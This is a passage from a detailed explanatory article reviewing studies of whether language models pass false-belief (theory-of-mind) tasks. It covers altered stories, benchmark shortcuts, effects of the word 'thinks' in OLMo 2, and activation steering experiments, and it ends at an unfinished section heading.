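GPT-3.5's answers could also depend on meaningless details. Ullman first reported that it completed "She loves eating" with "chocolate" in the story about the transparent bag, but the prompt contained an extra space. Without the space, the more likely answer was "popcorn".

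Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score, because someone with a general method would not fail in these ways. He also rejects the dilemma, because the tests can be valid for children and still show little about a program that might reach the same answers differently.

After criticism of this kind, Kosinski revised his tasks and published the new results in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task now had eight scenarios: one in which the character has a false belief, three in which she has a true one, and four that repeat these with the two objects or places swapped. A model solved a task only if it correctly answered two prompts about each scenario, 16 in all. A model guessing between two words would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, again performing like six-year-olds.

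A model can't get that score by repeating the label, because in some of the new scenarios Sam looks inside the bag or a cousin tells her what it contains. But Kosinski did not include transparent containers. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) did, in a larger set of stories with Ullman's alterations. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the original stories about moved objects and 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move. It got 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

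An older version of GPT-3 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations. It did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories, so it may have named the object's real location more often. GPT-4's scores of zero suggest that it had learned the standard plot more thoroughly.

Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models on six sets of questions about social reasoning. The best model scored 96% on one set about moving shapes. On another, about tactless remarks, no model did better than always giving the most common answer would. They conclude that the models have some of the abilities these tests measure, but not robustly.

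### From seeing to believing

Transparent containers may make a story harder for reasons unrelated to belief. A model might fail to infer from "transparent" that a character can see the contents, or might treat a label as important because the story mentions it. Shapira and colleagues raise the second possibility. They also point out that people rarely write about someone who sees a bag of popcorn and correctly believes that it contains popcorn, so a model trained on human text may predict a surprise.

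In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested several such explanations by adding the step that a model might have missed. In one of their stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They ran each of 14 stories 20 times.

| Wording | GPT-4 correct (%) |
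|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20 |
| The container is "see-through" | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40 |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27 |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56 |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90 |

Guessing would score 50%. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the errors did not come from a gap in vocabulary. GPT-4 did well only when the story explicitly stated that Anna recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer recognition from looking, and that it was doing more than matching patterns.

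The result rules out the simplest shortcut, since a model that always repeated the label would have stayed at the bottom of the table. But it is weak evidence of GPT-4's competence. A false-belief task is supposed to test whether a model can work out what someone believes from what she can see. Once the story says that Anna recognises what is inside, the model has little of that inference left to make.

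Neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues gave the altered stories to people, who also make mistakes. Without a human score, we can't tell whether GPT-4's 83.3% on one alteration is unusually low. But occasional mistakes can't explain a score of 0% when there are only two plausible answers.

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a letter about the published version of Kosinski's study. It proposes using transparent containers to test whether developers trained a model specifically on false-belief tasks. Pang and colleagues argue that such a model would attribute false beliefs to characters whenever the plot resembled those tasks. But a model could also learn the plot from ordinary text, which contains many descriptions of these famous tests, so failure wouldn't show that anyone had deliberately trained it on them. Pang and colleagues also ask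 for tasks with radically different patterns, beyond new names and objects, and these are a better way to find out how far a model's success generalizes.

### Reasoning models on new versions

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave altered stories to models trained to reason before answering. They wrote new stories for each of Ullman's alterations, because the models might have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude, the last with its reasoning switched on and off. A model earned full marks if its answer and explanation were both right, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

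Every model got full marks (a score of 1) on the standard stories about moved objects. When one belief was nested inside another, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look?", only Grok-3-mini scored lower, at 0.67. The next table gives the average scores on the altered stories. The first column combines ten questions about five alterations, and each of the others covers two questions about a single story.

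| Model | Five other alterations | Transparent containers | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude, no reasoning | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The published scores leave out the question about the person who moved the object. On the five alterations in the first column, Claude did better with reasoning than without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and gave the right answer only after a follow-up question. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that reasoning helps a model find an answer it could already give, more than it adds a new ability. With ten questions per model, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

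Nearly every model failed on two alterations, the same two on which GPT-4 had scored 0% in 2023. In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude wrote "This is a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It had noted that the flower was on the suitcase, but it did not consider whether Adu would see it when he came in. This is what one would expect of a model that recognises a familiar plot and gives the familiar answer.

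De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the two hard stories require picturing the scene, since recognising the plot wouldn't account for the models' success on other kinds of story, such as ones about white lies. Yet the models mostly succeeded with a see-through shoe box when the text said "you can see what is inside", and they also succeeded when Lin phoned Adu about the move. The models seem to have trouble when a character would learn something by looking but the story doesn't say so, much as GPT-4 did with Anna.

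The answer key for the "on" story is also doubtful. In Ullman's version John looks around the room, but the new version omits this and says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader might answer for the moment when Adu walks in and still expects to find the flower on the chest. The study has no human baseline to show how common that reading is.

Benchmark scores that de Haan and colleagues take from earlier work give another reason for caution. On reworded stories about moved objects, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones. o1-preview had the higher average, 68.0% against 59.5%, but it seems to have attributed false beliefs to characters in many stories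 where they had none.

### Creating beliefs by moving people and objects

A model that can say where John will look may still be unable to use that information. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 tracked characters' beliefs but struggled to choose suitable actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test of this kind. A model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe a phone is in the cupboard when it is in the drawer. It can't talk to Liam, so it has to bring him into the room, put the phone in the cupboard while he is there, send him out and then move it to the drawer.

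They used 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Some goals combined up to three beliefs, and some involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. For every goal, they also wrote a story in which it came true and asked the model questions about the story. The table covers the 440 tasks that required a false belief. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question correctly.

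| Model | Answered all questions (%) | Achieved the goal by acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

The model that scored highest on the questions was the worst of these four at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It passed only the question version of 62 tasks and only the acting version of 74 others. Two older Claude models almost never achieved a false-belief goal.

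After excluding anyone who failed two simple examples, Slater and colleagues had 40 people do the same tasks by dragging objects and characters on a screen. Only GPT-5 did better than these participants, who performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found false beliefs harder to create than true ones. The comparison is rough because the models worked in text and each person attempted only 15 tasks.

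There is no question to answer, so a model can't succeed by naming the object's old location. GPT-5's success therefore rules out the shortcut that Ullman exposed, but not a recipe such as "show the object, send the person out, move the object". That recipe would achieve many of the simpler goals, though goals that combine several beliefs require a model to adapt it without undoing what it has already achieved.

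GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may depend more than people on associations between words. But with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.7 points for a model that passes 80% of them, which is enough to explain most of GPT-5's variation.

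### A rule that solves a benchmark

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut by accident after training a model on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions like "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" The model did better on questions with three or four nested beliefs (over 95%) than on those with one or two (89.5%), although the longer ones should be harder. This happened because the longer questions can be answered with a simple rule, which is to ignore Emma and Jack and name the place where the beans were when Nathan left. The rule gives the right answer to 95% of all questions in the benchmark and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs.

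The same rule gives the right answer for both John and Mark. For a question about Nathan alone, it is close to the correct method. If the question also involves Emma, the rule should fail when she left first and Nathan then saw someone move the beans. Such cases must be rare in Hi-ToM, since the rule scores 99%.

Zhong and colleagues then audited eight benchmarks in two ways. First, they showed a language model a small sample of items and asked it to propose shortcuts, such as naming the object's last-seen location. They turned each proposal into a program and ran it on other items. If A(h) is the accuracy of rule h and A₀ is the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer, they counted the rule as a plausible shortcut when

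A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference was statistically significant. Secondly, they measured how much surface features Z, such as the length of an answer option, reveal about whether an option is correct, Y. The measure is the mutual information I(Z; Y) divided by the entropy of Y, so that 0 means no information and 1 means that the feature settles the matter. They flagged a benchmark if the average over features reached 0.15.

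Of the eight benchmarks audited, Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed, while OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed. Questions about where things are, or where people think they are, were more vulnerable than questions about intentions. Slater and colleagues built their planning tasks with ExploreToM's method of tracking beliefs, but the audit doesn't apply directly to tasks in which a model acts.

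Zhong and colleagues call the benchmarks that passed "shortcut-free", which is too strong. The audit can detect only rules that a language model proposes, and a rule that beats guessing by 15 points would go unnoticed. The audit also passes or fails each benchmark as a whole, so the "clean" training data are the benchmarks that passed, with their items unchanged.

To test the effect of the training data, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 94–96%, depending on the training method, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%. They then trained the same model on OpenToM. In supervised training, it learned to give the correct answers directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

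| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM (%) | OpenToM, edited (%) | ToMATO (%) | ExploreToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 46.0 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 66.0 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

The edits reverse the right answer by changing a detail, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". After supervised training, the model's accuracy was 17 points lower on the edited stories than on the originals. After reinforcement learning with reasoning, it was 8 points lower, so that model was probably relying more on the details that matter.

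Zhong and colleagues also report a minimum for the share of correctly answered items that stay correct after editing. If a is the accuracy before editing and b the accuracy after, this minimum is (a + b − 1)/a, which is 59% for supervised training and 79% for reinforcement learning. It is calculated from the two accuracies alone, so it isn't further evidence. The true share could be higher, and finding it would require counting the pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly.

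The evidence on transfer is weaker. ExploreToM and Hi-ToM both failed the audit, so a gain or loss on either might reflect only a change in how well the model's habits fit that benchmark's shortcut. On ToMATO, the only benchmark in the comparison that passed, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by just 2.9 points and supervised training lowered it by 10.7. Most of what the model learned from training on OpenToM evidently did not transfer to other benchmarks.

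### Once the alterations are public

Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating altered stories, because developers could train models on its output. He apologised in a footnote for the examples he did publish. His concern was reasonable, since OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on some of the test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection that includes one of the six test sets Shapira and colleagues used.

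New names and objects, like those in the stories about Adu and Jake, prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it can still learn the alteration itself. A model that follows the rule "name the old place, unless the story mentions glass or something transparent" would pass the original cat story and the versions with transparent containers. But it would fail if John were still at school when someone asked where he thinks the cat is, because he couldn't see into the glass box from there. If that story were added to the test, a model could then learn another exception.

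A more demanding test asks for everything that each character believes. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Bob leaves before Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but fail to recognize that he thinks Alice also believes the ball is there. On 895 stories, the best model had an F1 score of 61.6 for listing the characters' beliefs. A rule that produces one place name would score close to zero on this task. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the gold answers, and the researchers had checked it against human annotations of only 21 stories, so some of the apparent errors may be legitimate differences about which beliefs are worth listing.

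## False-belief stories with balanced conditions

Ullman's alterations showed that models could fail on a changed story, but each one tested a single change to one of two plots. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a more systematic test, which varies four details independently to measure how much each one affects the answers. Two studies from 2026 gave the same passages to many more models and found that the answers depend a lot on whether the last sentence contains the word "thinks".

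### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

In one of the stories, David stores some wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. Marta later moves the wine to the fridge. In the false-belief version, David is out buying snacks when she moves it. In the true-belief version, he watches her and then goes out. In both versions he comes back wanting the wine, and the model has to complete either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The right word is "garage" if he missed the move and "fridge" if he saw it.

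The other two details are which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last. David can take his drink from the fridge before or after he stores the wine, and Marta can move the wine "from the garage to the fridge" or "into the fridge from the garage". Each place appears twice in every version. Four details with two options each make 16 versions of a story, so the 12 stories give 192 passages.

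The table shows the percentage of questions that some simple rules would answer correctly. The old place is where the object starts, and the new place is where it ends up.

| Rule | Missed the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, action | Saw the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, action | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the old place | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Name the new place | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
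| Name the place mentioned first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Name the place mentioned last | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Old place after "thinks", new place after an action | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Every passage has a partner that differs only in whether the character saw the object being moved, and the two have opposite right answers. A rule that ignores what the character saw gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%.

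A model can still pass by using a rule based on some cue to what the character saw. In these studies' sample stories, the character "watches" the move in the true-belief version, so a model could do well by naming the new place whenever that word appears. The rule from the previous section, "name the place where the object was when the person left", would also score 100%, because David always leaves after any move that he sees. Trott and colleagues endorse Halina's proposal, made for similar experiments on animals, to vary why someone doesn't see, for example with closed eyes, a barrier or a turned head. The 192 passages don't vary this.

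Researchers read the answer from the probabilities that a model gives to the two places as the next word:

log-odds = log p(old place) − log p(new place).

Positive log-odds count as naming the old place. If "garage" has a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1, so the model is right if David missed the move. This method also works for base models, but a model that only slightly prefers the right word gets the same score as one that is nearly certain.

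### People, GPT-3 and 41 open models

Trott and colleagues first tested a version of GPT-3, which got 74.5% of the passages right. It scored 73.4% when it could produce any word instead of choosing between the two places, so the answer format made little difference. The model favoured the old place after "thinks" and the new place after an action, although the study was not designed to test for this.

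They also recruited 1,156 people online, each of whom completed one passage. Of the 613 who remained after exclusions, 82.7% answered correctly. Most of those excluded had failed to say where the object was at the start and at the end of the story. If Trott and colleagues had dropped only the answers that named neither place, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

In February 2026, Trott and colleagues published results for 41 open-weight models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best score was again 74.5%, from 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, though the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one. Some larger models, tested separately,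 did no better than the best of the 41. For example, Llama 3 70B reached 73.4% after instruction training.

Trott and colleagues measured the effect of what the character saw by comparing how often a reader named the old place in false-belief and true-belief stories. People showed a larger effect than any of the models. The models' log-odds also did not fully account for people's answers. For every model, adding whether the character saw the move improved the prediction.

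The apparent size of the human advantage depends on which participants are excluded. When a test has equal numbers of true- and false-belief stories, this effect is twice the accuracy minus 1. That gives about 0.65 for the people who passed the checks and 0.49 for the best models, but about 0.46 for the larger group of people, whose accuracy was 73.1%. Trott and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the smaller group: three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that people weren't reading. But nobody removed the models' answers when they got the check questions wrong, and GPT-3 answered both correctly for only 86% of the passages.

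"Thinks" also affected people's answers. In a statistical model of those answers, the odds of naming the old place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after an action. The size of this effect was at the 49th percentile of the 41 language models. Trott and colleagues suggest that such a word-level effect may be easier to learn from text than how to work out what David believes, which requires keeping track of people and events.

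The 49th percentile depends partly on which models were tested, because larger models generally had a stronger "thinks" effect. A sample with fewer small models would have put people lower in the range. A similar average effect also doesn't mean that models and people respond to the same passages. The model that best predicted how human answers varied between passages accounted for only 26% of the variation, though some of the rest must be noise because only about three people read each passage.

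### "Thinks" helps on false beliefs and hurts on true ones

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models from six families on the same passages. The word "thinks" made models more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when he had seen it. We would expect this if the word pushes models towards the old place in both kinds of story. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would have overstated the benefit of size.

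The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of their main training on text, before any instruction training. The last two columns show averages across the false- and true-belief stories.

| Parameters | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | Average, action | Average, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
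| 1 billion | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100 | 68.8 | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 | 71.9 | 56.3 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |

One sentence in the paper says that "thinks" hurt performance on false-belief stories, but these figures from the same page show that it helped.

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 93.8% on false-belief stories with "thinks", but 18.8% on true-belief stories with the same wording. The average is 56.3%, close to the 50% that a model would get by always naming the old place after "thinks". When the sentence described an action instead, the average was 71.9%, so the model could make some use of what David saw.

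The measure d′ shows how well a model tells two kinds of item apart, separately from any general leaning towards one answer. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the old place in 93.8% of false-belief stories and 81.2% of true-belief ones, for a d′ of about 0.65. With an action, it did so in 54.2% and 10.4%, for a d′ of about 1.36. "Thinks" therefore made the model much more likely to name the old place, and may also have made it less responsive to what David saw. The first effect is far too large to be chance, but the fall in d′ could be chance, since each group had only 48 passages.

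In the 7-billion-parameter model, "thinks" raised the average score. When the wording used an action instead, this model named the new place in 94 of 96 passages, regardless of what the character had seen. With "thinks", it named the new place less often, and its answers varied with what the character had seen. The same bias that makes a larger model's answers worse can therefore improve a smaller model's score.

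The 13-billion-parameter model's four results average 64.1%, about ten points below what Trott and colleagues report for the base model of the same size on the same passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested a checkpoint from before a final phase of training on selected text. They also adjusted the probabilities to count only whole words, so that the probability of "box" excludes cases where it begins "boxes". Either difference could contribute to the gap, and a gap this large is a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

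### Instruction and reasoning training

Training a model to follow instructions partly reduced the crossover. The main gain was on false-belief stories that ended with an action, where base models do badly. Training for reasoning instead widened the difference between "thinks" and an action, and it lowered accuracy on true-belief stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises models for false-belief stories with "thinks" and makes them less robust elsewhere.

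This conclusion needs qualifying because they scored the reasoning models on the probability of the next word, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. A model trained to think before it answers may do badly when it has to answer at once. The result is therefore compatible with de Haan and colleagues' finding that letting Claude reason first raised its score on some of the altered stories and lowered it on none. The effect also may not be general, since only two of the six families had reasoning versions.

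In the OLMo 2 family, instruction training helped the smaller models somewhat on false-belief stories but made the 32-billion-parameter model clearly worse on true-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this model had learned the usual plot of a false-belief task so thoroughly that it gave too little weight to details that departed from it.

### Scoring both wordings together

A model may pass with one wording and fail with the other, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues also use a stricter score. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly both when the sentence says "thinks" and when it describes an action, with the rest of the passage unchanged. Under this score, a model that names the old place after "thinks" and the new place after an action gets 0% on both kinds of story instead of 50% overall. Random guessing gets 25%.

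The table above limits each model's strict score, which is the share of passages on which it gets both wordings right. If a model's accuracies on the two wordings are a and b, its strict score must be at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. The ranges below follow from these limits.

| Parameters | Strict score, false belief (%) | Strict score, true belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0–25 | 52–75 |
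| 7 billion | 0–4 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 48–54 | 8–19 |
| 32 billion | 81–83 | 10–35 |

The two smaller models do badly on false-belief stories and the two larger ones on true-belief stories, the pattern Kouwenhoven and colleagues report. Someone who looked only at the false-belief scores would conclude that the ability grows steadily from 7 billion parameters upwards.

Strict scoring still doesn't pair a false-belief story with its true-belief partner, so a model that always names the old place would get 100% on the false-belief stories and 0% on the true-belief ones. The two scores have to appear side by side, as they do in the paper. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that it is fair to credit a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well on both. That seems too demanding, because adults also found the true-belief stories somewhat harder. A better standard would be that the gap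 between a model's two scores is no larger than the gap for people.

### When the effect appears during training

OLMo 2's training data is public, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could check whether the models had seen the test passages before. They found none of the 192 passages in the data used for instruction training. An index of the web pages in the main training data listed seven links to archives related to the test, but the saved pages didn't contain the passages. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, although the training data will have included many other stories with the same plot.

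They then tested the saved copies on these passages and on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on BLiMP after reading about 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It needed at least 300 billion, about 12 times as many, before its score on the false-belief passages stayed above chance. Even then, that score kept fluctuating, while its BLiMP score remained stable.

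*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) also followed OLMo 2 through training and compared it with Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text. Pythia stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters, and the smallest OLMo 2 did too, despite training on trillions of tokens. This suggests that a model must be large and trained on a lot of text to score above chance.

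In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the effect of "thinks" appeared late in the main phase of training. Accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped suddenly at about the same time as accuracy on false-belief stories with an action rose. Later instruction training further improved accuracy on the false-belief stories with an action but left the results with "thinks" almost unchanged.

The late appearance is compatible with a simple word association as well as a more sophisticated explanation, even though one might expect a word association to develop early and in small models. An association between "thinks" and error can affect responses to these stories only once a model tracks where the object really is, because until then it cannot identify which place would be the error.

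### A word association or a reasonable inference?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate "thinks" with a contrast between what someone believes and what is true. People might make a similar association for a good reason. A speaker who knows that David is right could have said "knows", so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong (an anti-presupposition). On that reading, the effect is a sensible response to an odd sentence, since "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" suggests a problem even after a story in which everyone can see that the wine is there.

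The task may encourage this response. A model that completes a sentence is predicting what a writer would put next, and a writer rarely has reason to begin "David thinks" unless David is mistaken. Trott and colleagues asked 21 instruction-trained models "Where does David think the wine is?" instead of having them complete a sentence. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62.0%, and the best models didn't improve. But the question still contains "think", so this experiment can't show whether the verb or the sentence-completion format caused the errors.

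The word "thinks" affects the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model much more than it affects people, which is one reason to doubt that models and people are doing the same thing. In people, it multiplied the odds of naming the old place by about 2.8. In the model, the figures above give a ratio of about 13 in false-belief stories and 37 in true-belief ones, so the word seems to override most of the story. These ratios aren't strictly comparable with the human one, which comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between stories. But that adjustment usually makes a ratio larger, so it can't explain why the human one is so much smaller.

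Rivière and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing who the last sentence is about. Marta moved the wine, so she knows where it is in every version, and "fridge" is always right. But when the sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 tended to favour "garage", the old location. The odds of the old location over the new one were about nine times as high with "thinks" as with a sentence about an action. The model was usually right about where the wine ended up and who had moved it, so it had access to the facts it needed. GPT-3.5 had made the same mistake in Ullman's question about Mark and the cat, again more strongly after "thinks".

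No humans answered the questions about Marta, so we can't rule out that people tend to make the same error. But "thinks" at most hints that Marta is wrong, and the story has just described her putting the wine in the fridge. A competent reader would give more weight to the story than to that hint.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about children. From about the age of four, children who have begun to pass false-belief tasks often start failing true-belief ones, and they pass them again only some years later. One explanation is that they use a shortcut, assuming that anyone who has lost sight of an object will look in the wrong place. Another is that they understand beliefs but find the question confusing, because adults don't usually ask where someone will look when the answer is obvious.

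Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested these explanations on 165 children aged four to seven. With the usual true-belief story, children who had passed a false-belief task got only 20% of the answers right. In another condition, a second character missed the move and the experimenter asked about both characters. This made the story more complicated but gave the question about the true belief an obvious purpose. The children now did well on both questions, although the shortcut would have given the wrong answer to one.

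The psychologist William Fabricius objected that the older children might account for this success. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) reply in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* that among children who had passed the first task, every age group got at least 75% right. They acknowledge that they hadn't planned this comparison. They also allow for a compromise, in which children understand beliefs but sometimes use the shortcut anyway.

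The questions about Marta can be compared with the children's results. When David misses the move, one character is mistaken and the other isn't, as in the condition that helped the children. If OLMo 2 had been failing only because the question seemed pointless, David's mistake should have made the question about Marta easier. Instead, it made the old place about two and a half times as likely relative to the new one, so David's false belief apparently interfered with the model's answer about Marta. The comparison is rough because the children answered questions about both characters and heard "look" instead of "think".

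A learned association therefore explains this model's results better than a reasonable inference does. The association can't fully explain the model's answers, because they also depended on what the character saw, especially when the sentence described an action. In people, the much smaller effect could still come from an inference about why the writer avoided "knows".

### One set of passages and one pair of wordings

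All these studies of models use the same 12 plots. The 192 passages are variations on them, so they provide much less independent evidence than 192 different stories would. Trott and colleagues and Kouwenhoven and colleagues agree on the effect of "thinks", which shows that it repeats across models, but a peculiarity of these plots would affect both studies.

The wordings also differ in more than one way. "David thinks the wine is in the" reports a belief, while "David goes to get the wine from the" describes an action. The effect could come from "thinks" being non-factive, or from any mention of a mental state. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend adding verbs such as "believe" and "assume", but these are also non-factive. Adding "David knows the wine is in the" to the true-belief stories would be more useful. If a model named the fridge after "knows" and the garage after "thinks", the difference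 between the two verbs would be responsible. If it named the garage after both, the effect would extend beyond non-factive verbs.

Neither of the 2026 studies with large samples includes closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Trott and colleagues left them out because their developers reveal too little about training. In an experiment on a different false-belief story, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character should expect to find the object, while GPT-4o gave it between 43% and about 77%, depending on the condition. But the character was mistaken in every condition, so a model could match GPT-5's result by always choosing the object's original location. A fair test of newer models would also need matching true-belief versions, worded both with "thinks" and with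 an action.

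## Measurements and interventions inside the model

The word "thinks" pushes OLMo 2 towards an object's old location, but the model's answers don't show how. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine what happens between the question and the answer. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in dozens of steps, called layers. Within each layer, a process called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last token must contain whatever the model uses to predict the next word.

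A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is true. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the activations while the model runs. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two texts and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. Steering or copying activations can give stronger evidence, because if the answer changes, the altered state must affect it. Interventions can also distinguish two procedures that give identical answers to every question, if they would give different answers after the change. Like behavioural results, these findings may hold only for the kind of text the researchers used.

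### A vector for "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried steering on the instruction-trained OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they chose because its answers differed so much between "thinks" and an action. They ran it on pairs of false-belief passages that were identical up to the last sentence. That sentence began "Ed thinks the keys are in the" in one passage and "Ed goes to get the keys from the" in the other. Subtracting the activations at the last token of the action version from those of the "thinks" version gave them what they call a think vector, v. They then changed the model's activations h on a new passage to

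h′ = h + λv,

where λ = 1 adds the vector and λ = −1 subtracts it.

A vector built from the story about Ed could carry details of that story, such as the names of the rooms. To prevent this, they steered each of the 12 plots with a vector built from the other 11. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12, where it had these effects on accuracy:

| Character | Last sentence | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
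|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | Action | Higher | Lower |
| Missed the move | "Thinks" | Lower | Lower |
| Saw the move | Action | Lower | Higher |
| Saw the move | "Thinks" | Little change | Higher |

Six of the eight results fit a pattern in which adding the vector favours the old place and subtracting it favours the new one. The other two come from adding the vector to a sentence that already contains "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the addition was redundant there and disrupted answers that were nearly all correct. Random disruption can't explain the results for action sentences, where adding and subtracting had opposite effects.

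Replacing "thinks" in the text had already shown that the wording matters. Adding a vector from 11 other stories can produce much of the same effect when "thinks" isn't in the text, so the effect doesn't depend on how the model interprets one particular plot. The effect also looks like a bias towards one answer. A vector that made the model better at tracking beliefs should have raised accuracy on stories where the character saw the move, but adding this one lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

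It is less clear whether the vector captures the meaning of "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that the paired passages differ only in whether they state the character's attitude, but, as in the behavioural tests, the wordings also differ in other ways, including a change of preposition from "in" to "from". The vector could reflect any of these differences. The model is unlikely to be simply copying the preposition, at least in Ed's story, where "from the" comes only before the old place. If the model repeated that phrase after reading about an action, it would name the old place, the opposite of the usual effect.

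Better-matched sentences could settle this. Subtracting the activations for "Now the keys are in the" from those for "Ed thinks the keys are in the" would remove the difference in the final words. Subtracting those for "Ed knows the keys are in the" would isolate the difference between "thinks" and "knows".

### The blue cup and the red cup

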